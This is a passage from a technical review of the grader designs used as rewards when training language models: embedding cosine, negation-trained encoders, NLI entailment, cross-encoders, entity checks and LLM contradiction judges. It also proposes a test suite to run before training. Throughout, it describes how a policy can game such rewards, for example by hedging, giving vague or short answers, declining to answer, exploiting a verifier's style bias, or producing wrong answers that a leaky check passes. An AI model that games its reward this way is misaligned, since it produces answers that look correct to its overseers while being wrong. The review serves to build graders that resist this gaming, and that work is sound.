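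Machine-written negatives offer another shortcut, because an encoder can learn to recognize generated text regardless of its meaning. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026), encoders trained only on negatives from a language model learned this shortcut and lost almost all their ability to search. Their average score was 1.71 out of 100 when the language model was simply prompted for negatives and 11.45 when it reasoned before writing them.

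### From contradictions to denials

Supervised SimCSE, a training method that Tianyu Gao and two colleagues published in 2021, made contradictions a standard source of hard negatives. It uses NLI data, with a sentence as the anchor, a sentence that follows from it as the positive example, and a contradiction as the hard negative. Training on these contradictions probably helps explain why the encoders with a lot of NLI training did much better in the negation tests by Chiang and colleagues and by Vahtola and colleagues. One drawback is that the method also teaches the encoder to overlook missing details, because the positive example can leave out much of the anchor. For example, "A man is making music" follows from "A man is playing a guitar on stage" but omits the guitar and the stage.

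A small proportion of NLI data is apparently not enough to repair negation. The widely used all-mpnet-base-v2 had NLI sentences among its roughly one billion training pairs, and it still handles negation poorly. The hard negatives in ordinary encoder training come mostly from search results. *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025) collected them with a large encoder and a similarity cut-off of 0.95, because many of the closest results are correct answers that nobody has labelled. This filter makes sense for search, but it could also remove the near-copies with one wrong detail that a grader needs to reject.

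Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, trained the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 specifically on negation and called the result NegMPNet. Their dataset, CANNOT, has 68,780 sentence pairs, half negated and half equivalent. Most of the negated pairs came from Wikipedia claims and their refutations, and a rule-based program made others by adding or removing a negation at the verb. A paraphrasing model wrote the equivalent sentences. Anschütz and colleagues added some human-rated machine translations and trained for one pass over the data.

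They tested it on DEMETR, a benchmark that inserts one specific error into a translation and measures how far the score falls. Replacing the whole translation with an unrelated one lowers the score by about 1 on DEMETR's scale with either encoder.

| Change to the translation | all-mpnet-base-v2 | NegMPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Negate it | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Replace a word with its antonym | 0.07 | 0.24 |
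| Replace a name | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Replace a number | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Change a person's gender | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The penalty for negation rose more than fourfold. The penalty for antonyms also rose, which Anschütz and colleagues take as a sign that the encoder learned to detect more than the word "not". But many Wikipedia refutations replace a word with its antonym, so the encoder had seen such errors in training. The penalty for a wrong name fell by two thirds, and the penalty for a wrong number was still very small. Anschütz and colleagues say that NegMPNet needs further work before anyone uses it directly as an evaluation metric.

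The same project released *all-mpnet-base-v2-negation*, trained on the first 90% of CANNOT. Judging by its published scores, it seems to have lost somewhat less of the original encoder's ability than NegMPNet did. On one test of grouping scientific papers by topic, for instance, the original encoder scores 48.4, this model 45.7 and NegMPNet 42.5.

### Wider negation and the problem of hedges

In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used more varied negations. They asked GPT-3.5 to negate each sentence in four ways: negating the verb, using words such as "no" or "nobody", using prefixes and suffixes such as "un-" or "-less", and substituting an antonym. The positive examples were versions of the sentence hedged with words such as "reportedly". The researchers discarded versions that differed too much from the original, which left 31,000 anchors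 and 248,000 training triples. Because GPT-3.5 wrote both the positives and the negatives, the encoder could not separate them by recognizing generated text.

HedgeMPNet is a further-trained version of the same base encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2. Training lowered the cosine similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" from 0.81 to 0.39. It raised the similarity between "Global warming is real" and "There is no doubt that global warming is real" from 0.78 to 0.85, so the sentence that agrees with the original now scores higher than the one that contradicts it.

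Using hedged sentences as positives is risky for a grader. Training pulls "I will probably go to school" towards "I will go to school", and a policy can add "probably" to any guess. The list of hedges that Truong and colleagues supplied to GPT-3.5 also includes "unlikely", "doubtful" and "impossible", which are closer to denials, so some positives may contradict their anchors. With hedged positives and no generated denials, the encoder's correlation with labels for negated and equivalent sentences fell from 34.9 to 15.3.

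In Truong and colleagues' experiments, training on negation data alone gave a slightly higher average on the four negation tests (55.6) than training on negation and hedging data together (54.2). Adding the hedging data mainly limited the damage to search, where the score on a smaller set of tests fell from 48.5 to 34.6 with both kinds of data and to 30.9 with negation alone. These figures support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the two kinds of data work best together.

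Cao's method reweights coordinates and requires no retraining. With it, encoders ranked a paraphrase above a simple denial in 81.9% of cases on average, up from 77.3%. The gain ranged from 0.9 points for gte-base to 6.9 for bge-large. The method also improved encoders built from large language models. With 200 training samples, SFR-Embedding-2_R rose from 58.5% to 71.5% on the SemAntoNeg benchmark, and gte-Qwen2-7B from 81.8% to 87.4%.

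Cao recommends using the weights only for tasks that depend on negation and keeping the original vectors for other tasks. A search engine can easily switch between the two, but a grader that returns one number has to combine topic and polarity. After reweighting, a simple denial still scored above the paraphrase in about 18% of cases.

### Negation in search

*NevIR* (2023) introduced a stricter test of negation in search. Each item has two documents that differ only in a negation, and two questions, one for each document. An encoder gets credit only if it ranks the documents correctly for both questions. Single-vector encoders scored below the 25% expected from random ranking. An encoder that ignores the negation tends to prefer the same document for both questions, which fails the item.

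van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test with newer models, including Promptriever, which its developers trained to follow instructions in the query.

| Encoder | Items correct |
|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 8.1% |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 19.0% |
| Promptriever (Mistral version) | 19.7% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | 39.0% |

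Building an encoder from a large language model therefore helps but does not solve the problem by itself. GritLM also learned to generate text, which van den Elsen and colleagues suggest may have helped, though they could not identify the cause. Targeted training brought HedgeMPNet, a much smaller encoder, to about the same level, with 40.6% in the test by Truong and colleagues.

A good score on one negation benchmark does not reliably predict a good score on another. The encoder gte-Qwen2-7B got 81.8% on SemAntoNeg, where chance is 33%, but scored below chance here. The encoders trained on negation had mixed results on ExcluIR, which tests exclusion with questions such as which films an actor appeared in other than a named one.

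| Benchmark | all-mpnet-base-v2 | NegMPNet | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NevIR (chance 25%) | 8.1 | 18.1 | 40.6 |
| ExcluIR (chance 50%) | 69.3 | 46.8 | 73.1 |

NegMPNet improved on NevIR but fell below chance on ExcluIR. Its training data came mostly from simple statements and their negations, so it may have learned little about words such as "apart". HedgeMPNet, trained on more varied denials, improved on both benchmarks.

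Van den Elsen and colleagues found the same limited transfer when they trained a search encoder, multi-qa-mpnet, on 948 NevIR items. Its NevIR accuracy rose from 11.1% to about 50%, but its ExcluIR score did not improve, and training on ExcluIR did not improve its NevIR score. Training on both gave scores close to the best on each, so the encoder could learn both forms of negation when it saw examples of both.

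Newer encoders are still insensitive to negation. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) added documents with negated facts to six search collections and measured how much of the required information the top 20 results still covered. On the RAG 2024 collection, the coverage score fell by 0.27 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B and by 0.25 for jina-embeddings-v5-text-small, compared with 0.13 for BM25, which only matches words. On another, the scores hardly changed. Any added documents on the right topic can push useful ones out of the top 20, so insensitivity to negation may not explain the whole loss.

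### Names, numbers and exchanged roles

Negation training can make a search encoder less sensitive to names too. Van den Elsen and colleagues trained multi-qa-mpnet on NevIR and compared its search results with those of the original. The trained encoder no longer matched exact terms reliably and favoured documents about other well-known people. They illustrate this with one query, so the evidence is only suggestive, but it is consistent with NegMPNet's lower penalty for replaced names.

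A plausible reason is that a denial keeps the names in the original sentence. The names then don't help the encoder separate the two sentences, so training does little to preserve fine distinctions between names. Embeddings also have a fixed length, so giving polarity more weight leaves less for everything else. Adding denials with different names as hard negatives would not necessarily help, because the encoder could reject them by the "not" alone. The training set would need sentences in which only the name is wrong.

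Several projects have used hard negatives of this kind, mostly for tasks other than grading. FAST-MEL uses a word-matching search to find the database entries most similar to each name in context, then trains on one of the ten closest wrong entries at each step. *Domain Adaptation for Japanese Sentence Embeddings with Contrastive Learning* (2025) creates negatives by replacing noun phrases in the anchor. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) tests encoders on closely related concepts from formal catalogues. Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked the right concept above a hard negative only 56% of the time, and smaller versions did about as well. Contrastive fine-tuning greatly improved accuracy on sets of three texts.

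Such gains can be misleading when the test contains the same kind of error as the training data. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) creates hard negatives with five rules, including changing an "increase" to a "decrease" and substituting a definition of a different type of thing. It uses the same five rules for testing, so a high score shows that the encoder learned those distinctions, but not that it would catch other kinds of error. The program that Li and colleagues used to test encoders could be a better check, because a developer could train on some of its edits and test on the others.

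There is much more evidence that encoders mishandle numbers than that training can fix this. Deng and colleagues found that encoders built from large language models did only about five percentage points better than older ones on numerical details. They suggest that developers may need to treat numbers differently from words rather than rely on ordinary text training. Training on negation data is unlikely to help. When Truong and colleagues trained the language model Llama-3-8B on their negation and hedging data, its score on school mathematics problems fell from 75.4% to 67.1%, mostly because of calculation errors. This is only indirect evidence about encoders, because Llama was answering questions rather than producing embeddings.

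Exchanged roles also seem harder to repair than negation. In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) trained encoders on negations, spatial reversals and changes in who does what to whom. The cosine fell clearly for negations and spatial reversals. For exchanged roles and similar changes, the average cosine also fell, but a threshold could not cleanly separate the wrong sentences from the correct ones.

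### Topic and polarity in one vector

The earlier example of an encoder that stores polarity in one coordinate shows why these repairs have a cost. Let q be the fraction of a vector's squared length that polarity takes up. If a statement and its denial differ only in the sign of that coordinate, their cosine is

1 − 2q

With q at 0.02, the cosine is 0.96. Lowering it to 0.40, about the score HedgeMPNet gives the hoax sentence, requires raising q to 0.30. But if affirmative sentences on every subject share the same polarity coordinate, two unrelated affirmative sentences get 0.30 of similarity from polarity alone. The remaining 70% of the squared length has to encode the topic, names, numbers and everything else.

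An encoder could avoid this by storing polarity in a different direction for each subject. It would then have to learn negation separately for many subjects, or learn a rule that reliably combines subject and polarity. Real encoders probably do something in between.

Ralev and colleagues give a more general argument, based on work by Kang and colleagues on models that match text with images. If the embedding of a phrase must stay close to the embeddings of all its parts, the best choice is roughly their sum, rescaled to length one. Like a plain average of token vectors, this sum loses who did what to whom. They conclude that for any encoder that groups texts by content in this way, some sentences with a changed role or negation will always be too close to the original for a fixed margin to exclude. The argument doesn't establish how common such sentences are.

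Their experiment measures the loss in search quality. The scores below are averages over a set of small search benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Encoder | Ordinary training | With structural negatives | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.439 | 0.401 | −8.7% |
| MiniLM-L12 | 0.467 | 0.424 | −9.2% |
| GTE-small | 0.481 | 0.442 | −8.1% |
| GTE-ModernBERT-base | 0.543 | 0.324 | −40.3% |

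The direction of the effect is consistent, but the training setup may explain some of the loss. Ralev and colleagues gave both versions of each encoder the same training time, so the version with structural negatives was probably trained on fewer ordinary search examples. The 40% drop is so much larger than the others that it may also reflect unsuitable training settings for that encoder.

Other repairs had similar drawbacks. On the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, a broad collection of tests, the average search score fell from 43.1 for all-mpnet-base-v2 to 36.1 for NegMPNet and 35.8 for HedgeMPNet. Both papers describe general performance as largely preserved, because the average over all tasks fell by less than two points. In that average, large gains in classification offset the losses in search.

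Some of the losses are a side effect of what the developers intended. ArguAna, one of the search tests, requires finding the best counterargument to an argument, so an encoder that moves opposing statements apart will do worse on it. NegMPNet's score fell from 46.5 to 19.5. But its score on a set of financial questions also fell, from 50.0 to 26.9, and polarity seems unlikely to explain that.

Stopping training earlier can reduce the damage to ordinary search. The version of van den Elsen and colleagues' encoder that did best on NevIR scored only 0.06 on ordinary web search questions. The version with the best average of the two scores reached 0.20 on those questions and lost only about one point on NevIR.

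A grader doesn't have to find the reference, so poor search performance matters less than tolerance of paraphrase, where the average losses were smaller. The correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 80.3 to 77.6 for NegMPNet and to 77.5 for HedgeMPNet. The losses may be larger on specialist text, since NegMPNet's correlation on biomedical sentences fell from 80.4 to 64.5. A developer who wants to grade medical answers should therefore measure paraphrase tolerance on medical text rather than rely on the overall average.

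### When a policy finds the remaining errors

A benchmark has a fixed mix of errors, but training a policy changes the mix. If the encoder learns to penalize negations heavily, the policy will produce fewer of them, and the remaining errors will be those the encoder still fails to penalize.

The DEMETR figures can illustrate this. Suppose a policy starts out right 40% of the time and makes three kinds of error 20% of the time each, with all answers equally well worded. Treat the DEMETR penalties as losses of reward, which is only roughly correct, and use the ideal policy described earlier, which multiplies each starting probability by e^(reward/β). With β at 0.05, the results are:

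| Answer | At the start | Trained with all-mpnet-base-v2 | Trained with NegMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 40% | 67% | 64% |
| Denial | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Wrong name | 20% | 3% | 14% |
| Wrong number | 20% | 28% | 22% |

NegMPNet almost eliminates the denials, but the policy ends up slightly less accurate than with the original encoder because the penalty for wrong names is smaller. If that penalty had stayed at 0.12, accuracy would have reached 72%. With either encoder, wrong numbers make up a larger share of the answers than at the start.

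The starting shares are invented, and a policy that mostly makes negation errors would benefit greatly from NegMPNet. But a developer cannot tell which of these cases applies from an encoder's average score on a negation benchmark. Such scores guarantee little. In Frias's test, replacing a weak encoder with one that had done well on matched pairs still left the drift guard near chance.

Hard negatives taken from the policy's own wrong answers would fit the task better than generic denials. The uncertainty study used similar negatives, which were incorrect answers to the same question. But as the policy changes, the developer would have to collect new errors and retrain the encoder, and each round would need a person or a program to judge which answers are wrong. If a reliable checker is available, using its verdicts directly in the reward may be simpler.

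Anschütz and colleagues, Cao, Truong and colleagues, and Ralev and colleagues all tested their repairs on fixed sets of texts, and none trained a policy against a repaired encoder. The reward experiments on exam explanations, medical images, X-ray reports and Tibetan all used unrepaired encoders. Comparing repaired and unrepaired encoders as rewards would be fairly easy, because the two medical-image studies used all-mpnet-base-v2, the base model for both NegMPNet and HedgeMPNet.

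In the X-ray example, suppose a repaired encoder lowers the cosine between "No pleural effusion" and the sentence that contradicts it from 0.90 to 0.40 and leaves the other values unchanged. Under the Chamfer reward, a report with a false effusion would then score 0.940 instead of 0.990, less than a report that omits the finding or rewords it correctly (both 0.970). But a report that states both that there is an effusion and that there is none would score 0.975, still more than the correct rewording.

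## Checks that read the answer and the reference together

Even a retrained encoder computes the vector for "Take 500 mg of paracetamol every six hours" without access to the text it will be compared with. That text might differ in the dose, the drug or the schedule, so the vector has to preserve all three in a fixed number of coordinates. The cosine then combines all the differences into one number.

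A joint reader takes the answer and the reference as a single input. Its attention mechanism relates the tokens of the two texts at every layer, so "5000" in the answer can directly affect how the model processes "500" in the reference. The model learns to judge answers from labelled pairs instead of applying a fixed formula such as cosine similarity, so it can in principle learn to accept "0.5 g" for "500 mg" and reject "5000 mg".

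Search engines mostly compare precomputed vectors because reading a query together with each of millions of documents would take too long. A grader compares each answer with only one reference. Scoring 12,000 answers takes 12,000 passes with either method, and a model that reads both texts together has an input only about twice as long if the texts are similar in length. The usual argument for separate vectors therefore hardly applies to grading, where the compute needed depends mainly on the size of the model.

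### Similarity scores from a cross-encoder

A cross-encoder reads both texts together and outputs one score. *The Semantic Illusion* compares a cross-encoder with other methods on HaluEval, a dataset of plausible wrong answers. Every method except the language model judge used a threshold meant to catch about 95% of wrong answers.

| Method | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Difference (points) |
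|---|---|---|---|
| bge-base-en-v1.5, cosine | 94.3% | 100% | −5.7 |
| text-embedding-3-large, cosine | 94.9% | 100% | −5.1 |
| BGE reranker, a cross-encoder | 94.9% | 99% | −4.1 |
| Two NLI models combined | 93.2% | 57% | +36.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 67.0% | 7% | +60.0 |

The last column also equals the share of right answers a method passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) presents a theoretical model of training on noisy pass/fail rewards, in which wrong answers die out if this difference is positive and take over if it is negative. At zero, the policy makes no progress. The first three methods would be useless as pass/fail rewards at these thresholds. The judge would be the best of the five, although it missed a third of the wrong answers.

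HaluEval compares answers with source documents, which is probably harder than comparing them with a short reference. But the cross-encoder's failure shows that reading the two texts together isn't enough to catch false answers. A reranker learns to score how relevant a passage is to a query, and a false answer can be as relevant as a true one. More generally, a cross-encoder learns to score whatever its training labels measured, which is often topic.

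Better training labels improve these checks. In *Revisiting NLI* (Balamurali and Cheng, 2025), BEM, a small model trained to judge whether two answers to a question are equivalent, agreed with human annotators on 82.3% of answers. PrefBERT, which reads both texts together and was trained on quality ratings, was also a much better reward than BERTScore in the experiment described earlier.

### Entailment in both directions

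An NLI model detects entailment and contradiction, which are closer than relevance to what a grader needs to know. If the answer follows from the reference but the reference doesn't follow from the answer, the answer leaves something out. If the entailment holds only in the other direction, the answer adds something.

Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, turned this into a score. A small model first combines the question with each answer to make a full statement, so that "ascorbic acid" becomes a claim about scurvy. An NLI model then estimates the probabilities of entailment and neutrality in each direction. With g for the reference statement and p for the model's,

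D(g → p) = P(entailment) + 0.30 × P(neutral)

score = 0.85 × D(g → p) + 0.15 × D(p → g)

An NLI model that was always right and fully certain would give these scores:

| Relation to the reference | Reference to answer | Answer to reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | entails | entails | 1.00 |
| Leaves something out | entails | neutral | 0.90 |
| Adds something, true or false | neutral | entails | 0.41 |
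| Correct, but a different answer | neutral | neutral | 0.30 |
| Contradicts it | contradicts | contradicts | 0.00 |

Yotkova and colleagues tested the score on 7,827 examples, sorted into eight classes from exact to contradictory. The score ranked the more correct of two answers higher 77.7% of the time, compared with 56.2% for BERTScore and 61.1% for COMET. A language model assigned most of the class labels, though human annotators largely agreed with it on a sample of 1,638 examples.

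The formula's faults would matter more in training than in evaluation. "Scurvy results from a lack of some vitamin" follows from the reference and would score 0.90, so a policy could increase its reward by being vague. Giving more weight to whether the reference follows from the answer would instead favour extra claims, such as "Scurvy results from a lack of vitamin C and iron".

The score is also low for valid answers that the reference doesn't cover, such as three cities other than those in the reference when the question asks for any three in Europe. Human annotators put 235 of 999 GPT-4o answers in this class. Their average score was 0.32, close to the 0.26 for wrong answers. Each score also requires two NLI passes and a call to the statement generator.

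Balamurali and Cheng used only the direction from answer to reference and added a flag for whether the reference appears word for word in the answer. They compared this method with GPT-4o on 3,000 human-labelled answers.

| Grader | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| BERTScore | 48.8% |
| NLI alone | 83.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.6% |
| NLI and word-for-word flag | 84.5% |

The paper's abstract gives 89.9%, but that figure is not in its results table. The other scores in the table imply that about 73% of the answers were correct, so a grader that accepted everything would score about the same. GPT-4o had to reply with a single digit, without reasoning, and much stronger models have since appeared. The result still matters where compute is limited, because the NLI model has orders of magnitude fewer parameters. Using the flag as a reward, though, would give the policy an incentive to list every candidate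 answer.

NLI models also become unreliable on texts unlike their training data. In *RECOM* (2026), which tests metrics on open-ended Reddit questions, an NLI model labelled 23.9% of randomly matched pairs as contradictions, though the texts in most of these pairs were unrelated. For two of the five language models tested, the rate was no higher on their real answers than on the random pairs. The NLI model that Frias tried as a substitute for cosine similarity fell to near chance on a second set of sentences.

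### Matching numbers, units and names

A short program can check numbers and names more dependably than a neural network. It extracts every quantity from the answer and the reference, converts units to a common base and compares the values. It looks up each name in a list of accepted equivalents, so that "acetaminophen" matches "paracetamol". This takes almost no compute, and it catches a tenfold dose error even when the rest of the answer matches the reference.

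The program doesn't check what the text says about the items it extracts. "Company B acquired Company A" contains the same names as "Company A acquired Company B", and "Do not take 500 mg of paracetamol" contains the right dose and drug. Extraction therefore also needs a check for negation and for who did what to whom.

A rule-based check also rejects right answers in forms its author didn't anticipate. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes this as a common problem in training on mathematics, where rigid rules fail many valid answers, while language model judges tend to accept wrong ones. Its experiments use a fast rule-based check first and send only the rejected answers to a small language model to be rechecked. If the rules rejected 40% of answers, a run with 12,000 scores would need 4,800 model calls instead of 12,000.

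Storing several accepted answers is another way to reduce false rejections. *A²Search* (2025), which trains a model on ambiguous questions, collects alternative answers in advance and calculates an F1 score from exact matches. Because F1 also falls when the model adds wrong answers, a long list of guesses doesn't earn full reward.

### Asking a language model about contradictions

A narrow instruction to a language model, such as "List every point on which the answer contradicts the reference," works better than a request for a general rating. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained Qwen3 models with a reward of 1 if a 32-billion-parameter verifier found no contradiction between the answer and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. They compared this reward with VeriScore, which rewards the share of an answer's claims that the pages support, and with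 a general quality rating from a language model.

| Reward for the 8B model | False claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | Chat quality (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| General quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| No contradictions | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Training on the general rating made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1, so the rating, much like cosine similarity, was not very sensitive to factual errors. Checking the whole answer in one pass gave two to four times the throughput of VeriScore, which extracts and checks each claim separately.

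Chen and colleagues' results go against OpenAI's advice to prefer a smooth score. When the same verifier rated answers from 0 to 10, the policy exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles. Pass/fail scoring still wastes groups in which every answer gets the same result, but it seems to have been safer for factual accuracy.

A model can pass a contradiction check by saying very little. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was weak, the policy wrote short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty prevented this. A model can also pass by answering "I don't know", which contradicts nothing. After training, the 8B model declined 55.2% of questions on one benchmark, while its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. An embedding reward encourages guessing instead, since a guess usually scores higher than a refusal. A developer who uses a contradiction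 check against a reference has to decide how much reward to give a refusal.

The grader's reliability depends heavily on the task. In *HALP* (2026), a study of errors by vision-language models, GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of three annotators on 97% of 200 cases. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to find incorrect sentences using retrieved documents but no reference answer. Its F1 score for those sentences reached only 0.34, compared with about 0.22 for flagging every sentence. A reference should make the task much easier, because the grader then only needs to compare two texts.

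### A reward that combines three checks

Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs*, combined three of these measures to train a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model. Their score is

S = α × cosine + (1 − α) × [β × NLI + (1 − β) × entities]

The NLI part checks the two texts for entailment and contradiction in both directions, and the entity part is an F1 score for the names and other entities in them. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.7, the cosine has a weight of 0.60 in the combined score S, NLI 0.28 and entities 0.12. The reward is +1 if S exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise, and the threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.8 during training.

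If each part runs from 0 to 1, an NLI score of 0 is almost enough to fail an answer. A denial with a cosine of 0.97, matching entities and an NLI score of 0 gets 0.702, which just passes at the start. By the end it fails, since even a cosine of 1 would give only 0.72. The entity score never has that much effect. An answer with a cosine of 0.95 and no correct entity still gets 0.85 if the NLI model misses the error. A correct answer with a cosine of 0.60 and an unrecognized synonym gets 0.64 and fails.

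The results don't show whether the extra checks made answers more accurate. On chest X-ray reports, training with this reward alone raised the BLEU-1 score only from 0.116 to 0.118. The full method reached 0.334, but it also gave the model the opening of the reference answer early in training, then gradually shortened that opening. That help probably accounts for most of the gain.

Yan and colleagues did not publish a comparison with the NLI or entity part removed. They varied α and β between 0 and 1, which drops terms at the extremes, but they chose among the settings using an aggregate of caption and word-overlap metrics. They did not count false findings in any test, so the experiment does not show how much either check contributes to factual accuracy.

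### Adding a check or multiplying by it

Suppose a factual check returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. One reward adds the check to the cosine with a small weight, as 0.9 × cosine + 0.1 × check. The other multiplies the cosine by the check. The group below has one wrong answer and two right ones, one of which the check wrongly rejects. The cosines are invented.

| Answer | Cosine | Check | Sum | Advantage | Product | Advantage |
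|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, nearly copied | 0.95 | 0 | 0.855 | +1.27 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Right, freely worded | 0.70 | 1 | 0.730 | −0.09 | 0.70 | +1.41 |
| Right, freely worded, wrongly rejected | 0.70 | 0 | 0.630 | −1.18 | 0 | −0.71 |

With the sum, the wrong answer still receives a reward of 0.855 out of a possible 1 and the largest advantage, even though the check detected the error, whereas the product gives it a reward of 0.

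Giving the check a larger weight would also rank the correct answer above the wrong one. If the wrong answer's cosine is higher by Δ, the weight must exceed Δ/(1 + Δ), which is 0.20 here. But when every answer in a group fails the check, a weighted sum still ranks them by cosine, so training reinforces the wrong answer with the highest cosine. Multiplying the cosine by the check result gives them all zero, and the policy learns nothing from that group.

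When the check rejects a right answer, that answer loses its whole reward under the product, compared with 0.10 under the sum. If it was the only right answer in its group, the policy learns nothing from that group. For a pass/fail reward, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy verifiers, gives the strength of the training signal as 1 minus the sum of the false acceptance and false rejection rates. If a check accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, the signal has 60% of its full strength but still pushes the policy toward right answers.

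With the same error rates and the cosines above, the product gives a right answer an average reward of 0.49 and a wrong one 0.095. The sum gives them 0.70 and 0.865, so it rewards the wrong answer more, even though a false rejection reduces the reward less than it does with the product.

This calculation treats the check's mistakes as random. If the check always rejects "ascorbic acid", the policy will learn to avoid that phrase, which does little harm when "vitamin C" is available. But if it rejects every valid answer that differs from the reference, training will remove useful variety. Such answers can be common, judging by Yotkova and colleagues' figures.

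*R2-Write* (2026), which trains models for open-ended writing, uses a similar gate to limit reward hacking. It counts the reward for good reasoning only when the reward for the answer is above zero. A sum can also work when its parts have comparable influence. Ma and colleagues added a preference score to their correctness score, and the number of fully correct answers on 94 hard questions rose from 48 to 59, compared with 50 for correctness alone and 53 for preference alone.

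OpenAI's graders could average or multiply scores. The guide's example averages a fuzzy match on a name with an exact match on an email address, so an answer with the wrong email can still earn 0.5. When scores are multiplied, the similarity score must never be negative. Subtracting the average reference, as in the exam study, can push a correct answer's score below zero. An answer that failed the check would score zero and so beat the correct one.

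### A test to run before training

A developer can find many of these faults in an afternoon, before spending anything on training. The developer writes five answers for each of a few dozen references, like these for "Take 500 mg of paracetamol every six hours."

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase in new words | Half a gram of acetaminophen, four times a day. |
| Near-copy with flipped polarity | Do not take 500 mg of paracetamol every six hours. |
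| Near-copy with a changed number | Take 5000 mg of paracetamol every six hours. |
| Near-copy with a swapped name | Take 500 mg of naproxen every six hours. |
| Topical words only | Paracetamol dosage, tablets, mg, hours, pain relief. |

The grader passes a reference only if it scores the paraphrase above all four other answers, so a tie is a failure. A grader that scored at random would pass one reference in five. The developer should test the complete reward, including any format bonus or threshold, and count failures separately for each kind of error. If the grader passes all of 60 references, its true failure rate on similar material is probably below 5%.

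Plain cosine similarity will probably fail this test badly. Useful additions based on Yotkova and colleagues' classes include a partial answer, a correct answer with a false claim added, and a valid answer that differs from the reference.

Someone other than the grader's author should write the set, because an author tends to write the errors the grader was built to catch, in the phrasing it was built to handle. For example, Frias's correction for shared wording did not generalize to a second set of sentences.

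The set should also include wrong answers sampled from the policy itself. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which studies checks that let some wrong outputs pass, found that three unrelated models already produced the same characteristic wrong outputs before training. The faulty checks then rewarded those outputs.

During training, the developer needs a measure of accuracy that doesn't depend on the grader. People can regularly label a sample of answers to prompts outside the training set, without seeing the rewards. According to OpenAI, the warning sign is a model that scores highly with the grader and poorly with human experts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* also recommends using new tasks, because reward on the training tasks shows what the grader rewarded rather than what the model learned.

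With 200 labelled answers, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points, so small declines will go unnoticed. Labelling whole groups of answers to the same prompt gives more information for the same effort, because the developer can count how often a right answer outscores a wrong one in the same group. If that share drops below half, the reward favours wrong answers, even if average accuracy hasn't fallen yet.
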